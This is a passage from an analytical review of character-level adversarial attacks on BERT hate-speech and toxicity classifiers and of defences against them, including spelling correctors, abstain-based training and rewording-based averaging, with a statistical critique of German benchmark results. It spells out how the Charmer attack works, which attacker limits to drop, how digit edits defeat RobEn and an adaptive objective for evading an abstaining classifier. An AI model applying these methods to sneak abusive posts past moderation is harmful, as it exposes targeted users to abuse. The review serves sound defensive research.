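They also built their own corrector, BERT-Defense. It splits each altered word into possible word pieces and calculates how close each is in spelling to the pieces in BERT's vocabulary. It then blanks out one position at a time and has BERT estimate which pieces fit the context, much as BAE does to find replacement words for an attack. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a score for each candidate $w$:

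$$P(w \mid \text{spelling}, \text{context}) \propto P(w \mid \text{spelling}) \times P(w \mid \text{context})$$

In one BERT-Defense example, a man is riding in a "voat". Suppose the spelling alone gives "boat" and "goat" a probability of 0.4 each and "vote" 0.2, while the context gives them 0.3, 0.02 and 0.001. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives "boat" about 94% of the total. BERT-Defense corrected the word to "boat", while a spellchecker that ignores context corrected it to "vote". If a word can be split in several ways, another language model, GPT, helps to choose the most natural sentence.

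Keller and colleagues altered 400 English sentences and measured how close in meaning the corrected versions were to the originals. Higher scores are better.

| Change to the text | Spellchecker | Pruthi and colleagues' corrector | BERT-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 0.596 | 0.416 | 0.832 |
| Inner letters shuffled | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.539 |
| Spaces removed | 0.459 | 0.400 | 0.820 |
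| Phonetic spelling | 0.397 | 0.302 | 0.569 |
| Look-alike symbols | 0.387 | 0.257 | 0.696 |

The spellchecker and the neural corrector of Pruthi et al. were weakest on phonetic spellings and look-alike symbols. The neural corrector did best on shuffled letters, as expected, since it ignores their order.

The corrector's low score on keyboard typos is more surprising, because Pruthi and colleagues had trained it on this kind of mistake. Its vocabulary may be part of the reason. In the sentence about the boat, it changed "ix", a typo for "is", to "imax", which looks like a word from a film review. Keller and colleagues don't mention retraining the corrector on other text, so their comparison may exaggerate how badly the method itself generalises. The comparison still shows how a corrector performs on a kind of text it was not trained on.

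BERT-Defense could in principle repair the German "recht", because it doesn't exempt known words from correction and a strong enough context could outweigh the perfect match in spelling. This also means it can introduce content that wasn't in the original. It turned a badly damaged headline about China giving US regulators access to something into "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over", which reads more smoothly than the spellchecker's attempt but has little to do with the original. A moderator who saw only the corrected version would have no sign that anything was wrong.

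BERT-Defense is slow. On Keller and colleagues' computer, it took 8 seconds per sentence, compared with 0.1 seconds for Pruthi and colleagues' corrector. At 8 seconds per sentence, one machine could process about 10,800 single-sentence posts a day.

Keller and colleagues scored the restored sentences but did not run a classifier on them. Their results therefore show that BERT-Defense restores text better, but not that it would protect a hate-speech classifier better.

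### Charmer and the limits on the attacker

Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that spelling correctors work against character-level attacks only because the tests restrict the attacker in unrealistic ways. Results like those of Pruthi and Jones had led many researchers to think that these attacks had a known solution.

The Charmer attack considers every character of the text and every gap between characters, including the gaps at the start and end, so "Hello" has 11 positions, five letters and six gaps. It can replace or delete a character, or insert one into a gap.

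The attack repeats these steps until the label flips or it reaches a maximum number of edits, which is 10 for most tasks:

1. Put a space at each position in turn and measure how far this moves the classifier towards a wrong label.
2. Keep the 20 positions with the largest effect.
3. Try every character of the alphabet at those positions, as well as deletion.
4. Keep the single edit that moves the classifier furthest.

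The first two steps eliminate most of the versions Charmer would otherwise have to try. A film review in the Charmer tests has about 214 positions on average. With an alphabet of 60 characters, trying every character at every position would take about 13,000 versions per edit. Charmer tries about 1,200, plus 214 to rank the positions.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer and earlier attacks on BERT classifiers for five English tasks:

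| Task | Charmer: success rate | Charmer: average edits | Pruthi and colleagues' attack | TextFooler (word-level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 98.5% | 3.7 | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 1.5 | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 100% | 1.1 | 57.6% | 92.3% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 97.0% | 1.6 | 62.2% | 79.6% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 97.7% | 1.9 | 17.7% | 80.6% |

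They then attacked the sentiment classifier protected by Pruthi and colleagues' corrector, and another protected by RobEn. Earlier tests of these defences had placed five limits on the attacker. The next table gives Charmer's success rate with one limit removed at a time.

| Limit removed | Against the corrector | Against RobEn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Use only lower-case English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
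| Leave the first character of a word alone | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Leave the last character of a word alone | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Leave words of fewer than four characters alone | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Change each word only once | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

With all the limits in place, RobEn stopped almost every attack, as Jones and colleagues had guaranteed. The guarantee covers only the typos they used to build the groups. Those typos don't include words with digits, such as "mis3rable", so RobEn treats such words as unknown and replaces them with a blank. An attacker who may use digits or punctuation can therefore delete almost any word from the classifier's input with a single edit that leaves the word readable to people.

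The corrector also stopped helping when Charmer attacked without any limits. Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool the defended classifier, slightly fewer than the 1.47 it needed with no defence.

Some of the limits are justified, because an attack that makes the important word unreadable may change the message. Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept that single words may lose their meaning as long as the sentence keeps its meaning. They check this with a sentence encoder, and the average similarity without the limits was between 0.88 and 0.90. This test is weak when applied to hate speech, as are the similarity checks in word-level attacks.

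The limit to lower-case letters has the largest effect, but it is also the least realistic one for hate speech. It rules out leetspeak, which uses digits, and splitting or joining words, which adds or removes spaces. These changes did the most damage in Wunderlin's tests.

The German spelling defence has not been tested against such changes. In the four posts that Khan and colleagues print, every altered word stays within all five limits, so their test appears to have used the conditions under which correctors do best. Their algorithm can also only replace one word with another, so it cannot rejoin "m o d e r a t o r" or split a sentence written without spaces, however good its similarity scores are.

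Abad Rocamora and colleagues think retraining the classifier on attacked text is more promising than correcting the spelling. When they trained BERT on Charmer's single-character edits, the success rate of a one-edit attack fell from 64% to 20%, but accuracy on unaltered film reviews also fell, from 92.4% to 87.2%.

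## Implicit defences: training the classifier on perturbed text

An implicit defence leaves misspelled posts unchanged and trains the classifier to handle them. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier, adds the altered posts to the training data with their true labels, and retrains it. Khan and colleagues also add altered posts, but give them a new label, "abstain". The classifier then learns to abstain on altered posts instead of classifying them, which makes the published success rates harder to interpret.

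### Abstain-based training

The defence has four steps:

1. Fine-tune an ordinary classifier with two labels.
2. Run the character-level attack on the training posts and keep the altered posts that flip the classifier's label.
3. Label these posts "abstain" and mix them with the original training posts, which keep their own labels.
4. Train a new classifier with three labels on the mixture.

The network itself barely changes. The matrix $W$ gets a third row, so the softmax divides the probability among three labels instead of two.

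Khan and colleagues don't give the number of "abstain" examples, but it was probably large. If the attack succeeded as often on training posts as on test posts, these examples made up between 38% and 48% of the mixture, depending on the dataset and on how many training posts the first classifier labelled correctly. On a real platform, far fewer users misspell their posts on purpose, so a classifier trained on this mixture may abstain too readily on ordinary posts.

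### How this differs from adversarial training

One of the printed GermEval posts tells another user "zu mehr denkleistung reicht es wohl bei dir nicht" (roughly, "you're probably not capable of any more thinking than that"). The attack changed "mehr" to "mwhr" and "reicht" to "recht". Suppose that the post's true label is "toxic". The three kinds of training then use these labels:

| Version of the post | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Abstain-based training |
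|---|---|---|---|
| Original | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| With "mwhr" and "recht" | not in the data | toxic | abstain |

In adversarial training, the loss for a toxic comment is $-\log p_{\text{toxic}}$ both with and without typos. This trains the classifier to give both versions the same label, so it learns to ignore the typos.

In abstain-based training, the loss for the altered version is $-\log p_{\text{abstain}}$. The classifier must label two texts differently when only their typos differ, so it learns to detect typos. It doesn't need to use the altered post's meaning, because a harmless post with similar typos also gets the abstain label.

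Khan and colleagues also visualised each token's contribution to the abstaining classifier's decision on the four printed posts. The contributions were much more spread out in the altered versions. One would expect this from a classifier that collects signs of tampering from the whole post, but a misspelled word also splits into more tokens, which spreads the contributions out even if nothing else changes.

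Their reason for not using adversarial training was its cost. In its full form, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each post:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $B(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may produce. The worst version changes whenever the classifier changes, so the developer must rerun the attack throughout training. In abstain-based training, the developer runs it only once, on the finished first classifier.

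This explains why they ran the attack only once, but not why they used a third label, "abstain". They could have trained on the same altered posts with the true labels, without running the attack again. They don't report that comparison, so it's unclear whether "abstain" is a better label than the true one. The true labels might well have done worse, since retraining on misspelled reviews barely helped Pruthi and colleagues' English sentiment classifier.

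### What happens to a post without a verdict

Khan and colleagues concede that their abstaining classifier makes no useful prediction about a misspelled post. How much this matters depends on what a platform does with the post.

If posts stay online when the classifier abstains, abstention serves the attacker as well as evasion does. If the attack's overall success rate of 73.1% holds for hateful posts that the undefended HASOC classifier would catch when spelled correctly, about 73 of every 100 such posts get through after misspelling and the classifier still catches 27. A classifier that abstains on 95 of them would leave at least 95 online. Under this policy, the defence makes moderation worse even though it mislabels hardly any posts.

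If the platform holds the post back, misspelling no longer helps the attacker, but ordinary users also have posts held back because of typos. People who write German as a second language, or who have dyslexia, would probably be affected more.

Sending the post to a human moderator avoids both problems but takes staff time. Suppose that a platform receives 100 deliberately misspelled hateful posts a day, of which the classifier abstains on 95, along with 2,000 harmless posts that contain an ordinary typo. The moderators' workload then depends on how often the classifier abstains on ordinary typos:

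| Abstention rate on harmless posts with typos | Posts to review per day | Share that are hateful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 115 | 83% |
| 10% | 295 | 32% |
| 50% | 1,095 | 9% |

Khan and colleagues don't report this rate, or the rate on correctly spelled posts. The training data offers some protection, because social-media posts contain natural typos and these posts kept their normal labels. The classifier may have learned to tolerate an occasional slip. But it apparently abstained on the GermEval post above, where the only two altered words, "Mwhr" and "recht", are mistakes anyone could make when typing quickly.

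The attack success rate alone does not show whether an abstaining classifier is useful. If abstentions count as failed attacks, a classifier that abstained on every post would have a success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Robustness figures for an abstaining classifier should therefore be reported alongside its accuracy and abstention rate on ordinary posts.

A platform could also combine the two German defences by running the spelling corrector only on posts where the classifier abstains, then passing the corrected text to the original classifier. Most posts would keep their original wording, so the corrector would have fewer chances to damage correctly spelled compounds, and the misspelled posts would still get a label. Khan and colleagues tested the defences only separately.

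### Why the attack has to take the defence into account

A low attack success rate can mean that the defence works or that the attack suited only the undefended system. Someone who wants to get past a new defence will change the attack. In an adaptive attack, the tester designs the attack with knowledge of the defence and runs it against the defended system.

The case for adaptive attacks comes mostly from research on images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting altered inputs. An attacker facing a detector has to fool the classifier without alerting the detector. Carlini and Wagner built both conditions into the attack's objective and got past the detectors. Khan and colleagues cite this paper when they acknowledge that detection-based defences are less effective than adversarial training. They chose detection anyway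 to avoid the heavy computation of adversarial training and to see how well BERT can recognise adversarial examples.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes another way to get misleading results. Some defences make the gradient useless to the attacker without making the classifier less vulnerable. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, but attacks that approximate it or do without it can still find inputs that fool the classifier.

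Something similar could happen with the German attack, which starts with the words that receive the most attention. If retraining changes the attention weights, they may become a worse guide to vulnerable words, and the attack would succeed less often even if the classifier were as easy to fool as before. Also running the attack with a leave-one-out ranking would help rule this out.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found more effective attacks on defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. They argue that no standard procedure fits every defence, so the tester has to work out how each one could fail.

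Chai and colleagues justify the same standard with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything about it is public. They add that the designs of many detectors are public. Platforms' own classifiers are less often public, and an outsider may never learn their details. Still, a defence that works only while it is secret could fail suddenly, and testing it only against attackers who don't know about it would not reveal that risk.

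An attack can prove that a defence has a weakness but not that it has none, because a failed search may have missed one. RobEn has a guarantee that doesn't depend on failed attacks, but it covers only the misspellings that Jones and colleagues permitted.

### What the German test measured

Khan and colleagues report that the character-level attack succeeded in 1% of cases against the abstaining HASOC classifier and in 11.1% against the GermEval one. They describe these as attacks on defended models but omit two important details.

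The attack success rate depends on how abstentions are counted. Suppose an attack alters 100 posts, and the defended classifier abstains on 80, labels 15 correctly and labels 5 wrongly. The success rate is 5% if an abstention counts as a failed attack and 85% if any change of label counts as a success. The published rates are so low that abstentions almost certainly counted as failed attacks. Otherwise, a rate of 1% would mean that the HASOC classifier hardly ever abstained on altered posts, even though it was trained to do so.

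It is also unclear whether they searched for new misspellings against the abstaining classifier or reused the misspelled test posts that had fooled the first one. The description "attack on defended models" fits a new search better, but it doesn't exclude the simpler test. Reusing the old posts would show only that the new classifier recognises misspellings chosen to fool the first.

Even a new search would not necessarily be adaptive. The original attack looks for edits that most reduce the classifier's confidence in its first answer. With two labels, this always increases the probability of the wrong label. With three, the probability can go to "abstain" instead. The following figures are invented:

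| Version of a hateful post | Hateful | Not hateful | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Edit A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Edit B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The original attack prefers edit A, because it lowers the "hateful" score the most, and the classifier abstains. Edit B would have made the post pass as harmless. An attack adapted to the defence would choose B, because it would maximise

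$$p_{\text{not hateful}} - \max(p_{\text{hateful}},\, p_{\text{abstain}})$$

which is positive only when "not hateful" is the most likely label.

An adaptive attack might also use fewer edits, or prefer typos that form real words, since the classifier has learned to detect signs of tampering. Khan and colleagues do not describe such an attack. Their low success rates are therefore good evidence that BERT can learn to recognise this attack's typos, but weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who knows about the third label.

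Adversarial training has the same problem. *Defense game*, an introduction to such defences from the Lamarr Institute, a German research centre, notes that this training makes models robust to attacks similar to those in the training data, but inputs produced in other ways can still get through. A classifier that has learned to abstain on single-letter typos may not abstain on leetspeak or on a post without spaces.

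### Averaging over several versions of a post

Chai and colleagues combine adversarial training with a different idea in their own detector, ARHOCD. An attack finds one wording that the classifier gets wrong, but the classifier should get most other wordings of the same message right. The detector therefore judges several versions of each post:

1. The language model LLaMA rewords the post $N$ times. The prompt warns it about misspellings, replaced synonyms and rephrased sentences, and tells it to preserve the meaning.
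2. Five classifiers (BERT and four related models) each score the post and all its rewordings from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful.
3. The detector takes a weighted average of all the scores and compares it with a threshold.

Suppose a classifier gives a misspelled hateful post a score of 0.2 and gives four rewordings of it scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. With equal weights, the average of the five scores is 0.64, so at a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags the post despite the typo. Unlike an abstaining classifier, the detector labels every post.

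Averaging over a post and its rewordings is only partly an implicit defence, because the classifiers read the rewordings as new text. But the average still includes the original post, whereas a spelling corrector replaces it.

For a single classifier with equal weights, Chai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the probability of a correct label:

$$P(\text{correct}) \geq 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

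Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores, and $\delta$ is the distance between the expected score and the threshold. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.2$, four rewordings guarantee a correct label at least 55% of the time, and nine guarantee it 77.5% of the time.

The formula assumes that the scores vary independently, which is unlikely when one language model writes all the rewordings and one classifier scores them. If the scores in this example had a correlation of 0.5, the same reasoning would give no guarantee, however many rewordings were used. The formula also assumes that the attacked post has the same expected score as the rewordings, although the attacker chose that post because its score was wrong. The formula explains well why averaging can help, but it is of little use for predicting how well a real detector will do.

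### Choosing the weights

ARHOCD gives some scores more weight than others. It cannot check which scores are right, because it doesn't know a new post's true label, so it uses disagreement as a clue. For any version $n$ of the post, the expected squared error of the classifiers' scores splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[e_n] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma_n^2] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{p}_n - y)^2\big]$$

The variance $\sigma_n^2$ measures how much the classifiers disagree about version $n$, $\bar{p}_n$ is their average score, and $y$ is the true label. If the gap between $\bar{p}_n$ and $y$ is the same for all versions, more disagreement means more error. The detector therefore first gives less weight to versions on which the classifiers disagree, and to classifiers whose scores vary a lot between versions. A small neural network trained on labelled posts then adjusts these weights.

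This reasoning fails if a misspelling fools all five classifiers in the same way. They would then agree on the wrong answer, and the initial rule would give that version of the post a high weight.

Chai and colleagues train the classifiers and the weighting network in turn on original and attacked posts, using different posts for each. A classifier usually does better on posts it has trained on than on new ones, so a weighting network trained on the same posts would learn to give it too much weight.

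### Results for the December 2025 detector

Chai and colleagues ran experiments on three datasets: ETHOS, with 998 comments labelled for hate speech; a set of 10,319 posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront; and PHEME, with 6,425 tweets labelled as rumours or non-rumours. The main text gives detailed results only for PHEME and leaves the other two to an appendix, so the figures below show how the method handles attacked tweets but don't measure hate-speech detection. The ETHOS test set has only 100 comments, so small differences on it are unreliable.

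The first experiment compared ways of protecting a classifier against four attacks. DeepWordBug changes characters, TFAdjusted replaces words with synonyms, TREPAT rephrases parts of the text with a language model, and ExplainDrive makes changes at several of these levels. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | Characters | Words | Sentences | Several levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
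| Adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
| Detect and restore altered text | 32% | 30% | 34% | 41% |
| Language model cleans the text | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
| Averaging over rewordings, BERT only | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Averaging over rewordings, five classifiers | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Adversarial training alone lowered the success rate of the character-level attack by only six percentage points. The two defences that restore the text did much better, beating every other earlier method for a single BERT classifier on all four attacks. Chai and colleagues, however, say in their review of earlier work that methods which improve the model are generally more effective. On this evidence, a developer who has the computing power to run a language model on each post should probably repair or reword the text before considering adversarial training alone.

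Averaging over rewordings worked only slightly better than having a language model clean the text. It did better on three of the attacks, but cleaning did better on rephrased sentences. The larger improvement under the strongest attack came from using five classifiers.

The second experiment tested the full detector, including adversarial training, against three attacks from its training data and one new attack, ExplainDrive. The next table shows the results when Chai and colleagues removed or simplified parts of the detector.

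| Version | F1, known attacks | Success rate, known attacks | F1, new attack | Success rate, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 84.9 | 10.6% | 82.0 | 13.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, classifiers only | 83.3 | 11.3% | 81.4 | 13.9% |
| No adversarial training | 80.3 | 13.6% | 77.6 | 16.8% |
| Fixed weights | 83.6 | 11.8% | 80.4 | 14.8% |
| BERT as the only classifier | 76.0 | 14.9% | 63.3 | 30.7% |

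Using several classifiers matters most. Ordinary adversarial training adds 3.0 points of F1 on the known attacks and 3.8 on the new attack. The gain on the known attacks is about two thirds of that from the more complicated version, which also trains the weighting network on attacked posts. The variable weights add less than two points in either case, so a simpler detector without them would keep most of the benefit.

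The gain on ExplainDrive, the new attack, is a little surprising, because Chai and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects mostly against attacks seen in training. But although ExplainDrive finds the important parts of a text in its own way, it then makes some of the same kinds of edits as the other attacks. The result shows that adversarial training can protect against a new mixture of familiar edits, which is easier than protecting against unfamiliar ones.

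The second experiment tested all the defences on the same altered texts. This makes the comparison fair, but it does not meet the standard that Chai and colleagues set with Kerckhoffs's principle. An attacker who knows about the rewordings would look for a text whose rewordings also score as harmless, and none of the four general-purpose attacks does this deliberately.

Rewording is also riskier for hate speech than for rumours, because an insult may depend on the exact word, while a reworded rumour is still a rumour. If LLaMA replaces a slur with a politer term, the rewordings could score as harmless and pull the average down, even if the original post was easy to classify. The prompt asks for the same meaning but doesn't mention tone. Chai and colleagues chose LLaMA partly because of a related difficulty, which is that many advanced language models refuse to process harmful content.

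The detector also needs far more computing power than a single BERT. For each post, it has to generate nine rewordings and run five classifiers on the original and every rewording, which makes 50 classifier runs. A platform could reduce this by running an ordinary classifier first and rewording only the posts it classifies with low confidence, but this would miss misspelled hateful posts that the classifier labels as harmless with high confidence.

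### Reading characters or bytes instead of subwords

Another approach is to change how the model reads text. BERT is vulnerable to typos partly because a single wrong letter can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. A model that reads characters or bytes (the numbers in which a computer stores text) doesn't group letters into such tokens, so "moserator" differs from "moderator" in only one of nine characters.

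The results on abusive text are encouraging but few. In tests by Gröndahl and colleagues, every word-based detector failed completely under at least one attack, but neither of the two character-based detectors did. Those two, a logistic regression and a neural network, held up about equally well. This suggests that character input matters more than model type, though both were also trained on the same Wikipedia comments.

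Both detectors predate BERT. The nearest modern comparison is the byte-based version of Perspective, which was only slightly better than a subword model once both had been trained on perturbed text. A developer who already has a subword classifier may gain more by retraining it on such text than by replacing it with a byte-based model.

A character-based classifier also gives no protection against an attacker who can see inside the model. HotFlip worked so well partly because such a classifier has a gradient for every letter, which BERT lacks. A character-based model should cope better with ordinary typos and the simple changes most users could make, but a white-box attack may be easier to run against it.

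## How the two defences compare on two German datasets

Khan and colleagues ran their character-level attack on each classifier once without a defence, once with the spelling corrector, and once with the abstaining classifier. Both defences stopped most of the attacks, but the corrector did better on GermEval and the abstaining classifier on HASOC. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Dataset | No defence | Explicit defence (spelling corrector) | Implicit defence (abstaining classifier) |
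|---|---|---|---|
| HASOC 2019 | 73.1% | 9.5% | 1% |
| GermEval 2021 | 93.5% | 5.3% | 11.1% |

The defence that did better on HASOC let through twice as many attacks as the other on GermEval, so a developer who tested only on HASOC would have picked the weaker defence for GermEval. The average rates of successful attacks over the two datasets, 7.4% for the corrector and 6.1% for the abstaining classifier, are close enough to hide this difference.

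Most of the reversal comes from the abstaining classifier. The attack's success rate against it was 10.1 points higher on GermEval than on HASOC, while the rate against the corrector was 4.2 points lower.

### Sampling error

A success rate $p$ measured on $n$ posts has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the range $p \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$ covers the true rate about 95% of the time. Suppose that the attack targeted every test post that the undefended classifier labelled correctly. That makes about 714 posts for HASOC (84% of 850) and 651 for GermEval (69% of 944). For the corrector on GermEval, the standard error is then $\sqrt{0.053 \times 0.947 / 651} = 0.0088$, or 0.88 percentage points.

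| Dataset | Spelling corrector | Abstaining classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASOC 2019 | 9.5% ± 2.2 | 1% ± 0.7 | 8.5 ± 2.3 points |
| GermEval 2021 | 5.3% ± 1.7 | 11.1% ± 2.4 | 5.8 ± 3.0 points |

Both differences are clearly larger than their margins of error. The GermEval difference would be too small to trust only if the rates came from fewer than about 170 posts, so the size of the test sets alone hardly explains the reversal. These margins account for chance in which posts ended up in the test set, but not for chance in training the classifiers.

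### Missing figures

Khan and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Fine-tuning starts from partly random values, so repeating it produces a somewhat different classifier. This is one reason Bornheim and colleagues averaged the outputs of up to 400 models for the same GermEval task.

Results from the GermEval competition also suggest that training details matter. Risch, Stoll and colleagues (2021) report in *Overview of the GermEval 2021 Shared Task* that the 31 entries on toxic comments had macro F1 scores from 0.36 to 0.72, although most teams used BERT-type models. They suspect that training settings account for much of this range. Suppose the attack success rate against each defence had a standard deviation of 4 points across training runs. The difference between the two defences would then have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and the 5.8-point gap on GermEval would be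 unremarkable.

The accuracy of the defended systems on unaltered posts is also missing. If the HASOC classifier still labels 84% of unaltered posts correctly after spelling correction, a success rate of 9.5% leaves it with 76% accuracy under attack. If the corrector damages enough compounds to lower the clean accuracy to 70%, accuracy under attack falls to 63%. The same calculation for the abstaining classifier also requires knowing how often it abstains.

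Neither the study nor the paper on BERT Probe gives the denominator of the success rates, but on HASOC the published decimals rule out all 850 test posts. The two word-level attacks on that dataset succeeded in 8.49% and 4.03% of cases. With 850 posts, 72 successes would give 8.47% and 73 would give 8.59%, so a rate of 8.49% could not occur. Nor could 4.03%, which falls between the rates for 34 and 35 successes.

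The attacks can't have targeted only the offensive posts either, because the HASOC test set has 136 of them and no total of 136 or fewer posts could give both rates.

A denominator of 718 works if Khan and colleagues cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, since 61 successes then give 8.49% and 29 give 4.03%. If 718 is the number of correctly labelled test posts, the classifier's accuracy would be 84.5%, close to the published 84%. Other denominators also fit, so this supports but does not prove the assumption that the attack targeted the correctly labelled posts.

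The code is public, so another researcher could rerun the attack and count. The HASOC classifier also appears to be downloadable from Hugging Face as *gbert-hasoc-german-2019*, but its page gives no accuracy, data split or number of training runs. Running this model on the 850 unaltered test posts would show how many offensive posts it catches.

### What the labels mean

Wunderlin explains that the HASOC organisers searched for topics and hashtags that attract hate, and that most of the posts concern politics. Eight amateur annotators labelled the posts using brief guidelines. They could discuss difficult cases but did not have to reach a consensus. Posts that relied on irony or insider knowledge were especially hard to label.

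The HASOC annotators agreed on 88% of posts for the two-way label. This sounds high, but when most posts are harmless, two people will often agree by chance. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each call 12% of posts offensive, they would agree by chance on $0.88^2 + 0.12^2 = 78.9\%$ of them. With an observed agreement of 88%, kappa is 0.43, which matches the value the HASOC organisers report.

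In this example, both annotators call a post offensive in 6% of cases and disagree in 12%, so when one calls a post offensive, the other agrees only half the time. A classifier trained on such labels will appear to make many mistakes on the offensive posts, and some of these may be on posts that people disagree about.

The German test set contains 714 harmless posts and 136 offensive ones, where "offensive" also covers hateful and profane posts. HateMonitors, the winning system in 2019, reached a macro F1 of 0.6162, compared with 0.78 and 0.81 for the best English and Hindi systems.

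GermEval is more balanced, with 594 non-toxic and 350 toxic comments in the test set. Trained annotators labelled a comment toxic if it had at least one of seven features. The table shows how common each feature was among the toxic comments. A comment can have several features, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The test figures date from before the organisers removed 148 comments to make the share of toxic comments similar to that in the training data.

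| Feature | Toxic training comments | Toxic test comments | Annotator agreement on test data (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 37% | 59% | 0.73 |
| Discrediting people or ideas | 32% | 5% | – |
| Insults | 18% | 16% | 0.83 |
| Vulgar language | 17% | 7% | 0.86 |
| Shouting in capitals | 15% | 20% | 0.88 |
| Accusations of lying | 12% | 15% | 0.76 |
| Discrimination against a group | 9% | 29% | 0.76 |

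Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for agreement by chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The GermEval labels therefore seem more consistent than the HASOC labels, although Risch and colleagues measured agreement on only 123 test comments.

Many of the toxic comments are not hate speech in the usual sense. In one example on the GermEval task page, a commenter asks which tech giant a man has sold his balls to. The comment is vulgar and mocking, but it doesn't attack a group.

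Toxicity also takes different forms in the test data, where sarcasm is much more common and attempts to discredit someone are much rarer. The training comments date from January to July 2019 and the test comments from September to December 2020, and the organisers deliberately took the two sets from different episodes of the show. This makes the test more realistic, but also makes it harder for a classifier to apply what it has learned.

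The classifier may also have been unable to detect shouting, which appears in one in five toxic test comments. Khan and colleagues print all four of their example posts in lower case, and if they also converted the text to lower case before classification, the capitals that mark shouting were lost.

### The classifiers against the majority baseline

The HASOC classifier has an accuracy of 84%, but labelling every test post as harmless would also give 84% (714 of 850 posts). On GermEval, labelling every comment as harmless would give 62.9% (594 of 944), so the GermEval classifier's 69% is a modest improvement of about 57 comments.

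For this reason, Risch and colleagues ranked the GermEval entries by macro F1. Labelling every comment as non-toxic gives a macro F1 of only 0.39, while the best entry reached 0.72.

Khan and colleagues don't say whether they measured accuracy on the test posts or the validation posts. The HASOC result would look worse if they used the validation posts, which they took from the organisers' training data. Since 89.3% of that data is harmless, labelling every post as harmless would probably beat the classifier by about five points.

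If they used the test posts, the accuracy reveals something about the classifier's errors. Let $TP$ be the offensive posts it caught, $TN$ the harmless posts it left alone, and $FP$ the harmless posts it flagged by mistake. The classifier labelled about 714 posts correctly, and there are 714 harmless posts, so

$$TP + TN \approx 714 = FP + TN \quad\Rightarrow\quad TP \approx FP$$

For every offensive post it caught, the classifier flagged about one harmless post. (The published 84% is a rounded figure, so the two numbers can differ by up to four.)

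This doesn't show that the classifier learned nothing. It could have caught all 136 offensive posts and wrongly flagged 136 others, or flagged nothing. Its accuracy would be the same in both cases, but its macro F1 would be 0.78 in the first and 0.46 in the second.

### Which way the labels flipped

These numbers also put an upper limit on how many of the successful attacks were evasions, assuming that the attack targeted every correctly classified test post and that the success rate is measured over those posts.

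On HASOC, 73.1% of the 714 attacks succeeded, or about 522. Only an offensive post can evade the classifier, and the test set has 136 of them, so at least 386 of the successful attacks (74%) must have made a harmless post look offensive. On GermEval, 93.5% of the 651 attacks succeeded, or about 609. At most 350 of these can be evasions, so at least 259 (43%) must have made a harmless post look offensive.

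The true number of false alarms is probably higher. An attack can produce an evasion only on an offensive post that the classifier had caught, and the classifier almost certainly missed some. The next table shows the resulting figures for HASOC if the accuracy comes from the test set.

| Offensive posts caught | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Macro F1 | Minimum false alarms among the 522 successful attacks |
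|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | 136 | 0.78 | 386 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.75 | 422 |
| 68 | 68 | 0.70 | 454 |
| 33 | 33 | 0.62 | 489 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 522 |

A macro F1 of 0.62 would match the winning system of 2019. In that case, at least 94% of the successful attacks were false alarms.

The same reasoning applies to GermEval. A classifier with 69% accuracy that caught 200 of the 350 toxic comments would have a macro F1 of about 0.67, the median among the competition entries. At least 409 of the 609 successful attacks would then be false alarms.

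The HASOC conclusion doesn't depend much on the 84% accuracy. If that figure comes from the validation posts, the test accuracy is unknown, but it would have to be below 44% for evasions to make up even half of the successful attacks. The choice of posts matters more, because the calculation would fail if Khan and colleagues attacked only a sample of mostly offensive posts. The decimals show, however, that they did not attack offensive posts alone.

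The "moserator" post is probably one of the false alarms. It jokes that a television presenter must have looked twice at a poll result, and it contains no insult or swear word. Khan and colleagues don't print its label, but the annotators most likely considered it harmless. If so, the typos made the classifier flag it.

All 522 successful attacks on HASOC could have been on harmless posts, since the classifier labelled at least 578 of those correctly. The published success rate of 73.1% is therefore compatible with no evasion, and it is little evidence of whether misspelling helps a hateful post get past this classifier. It is better evidence that a harmless post can lose its correct label when someone picks the worst possible typos.

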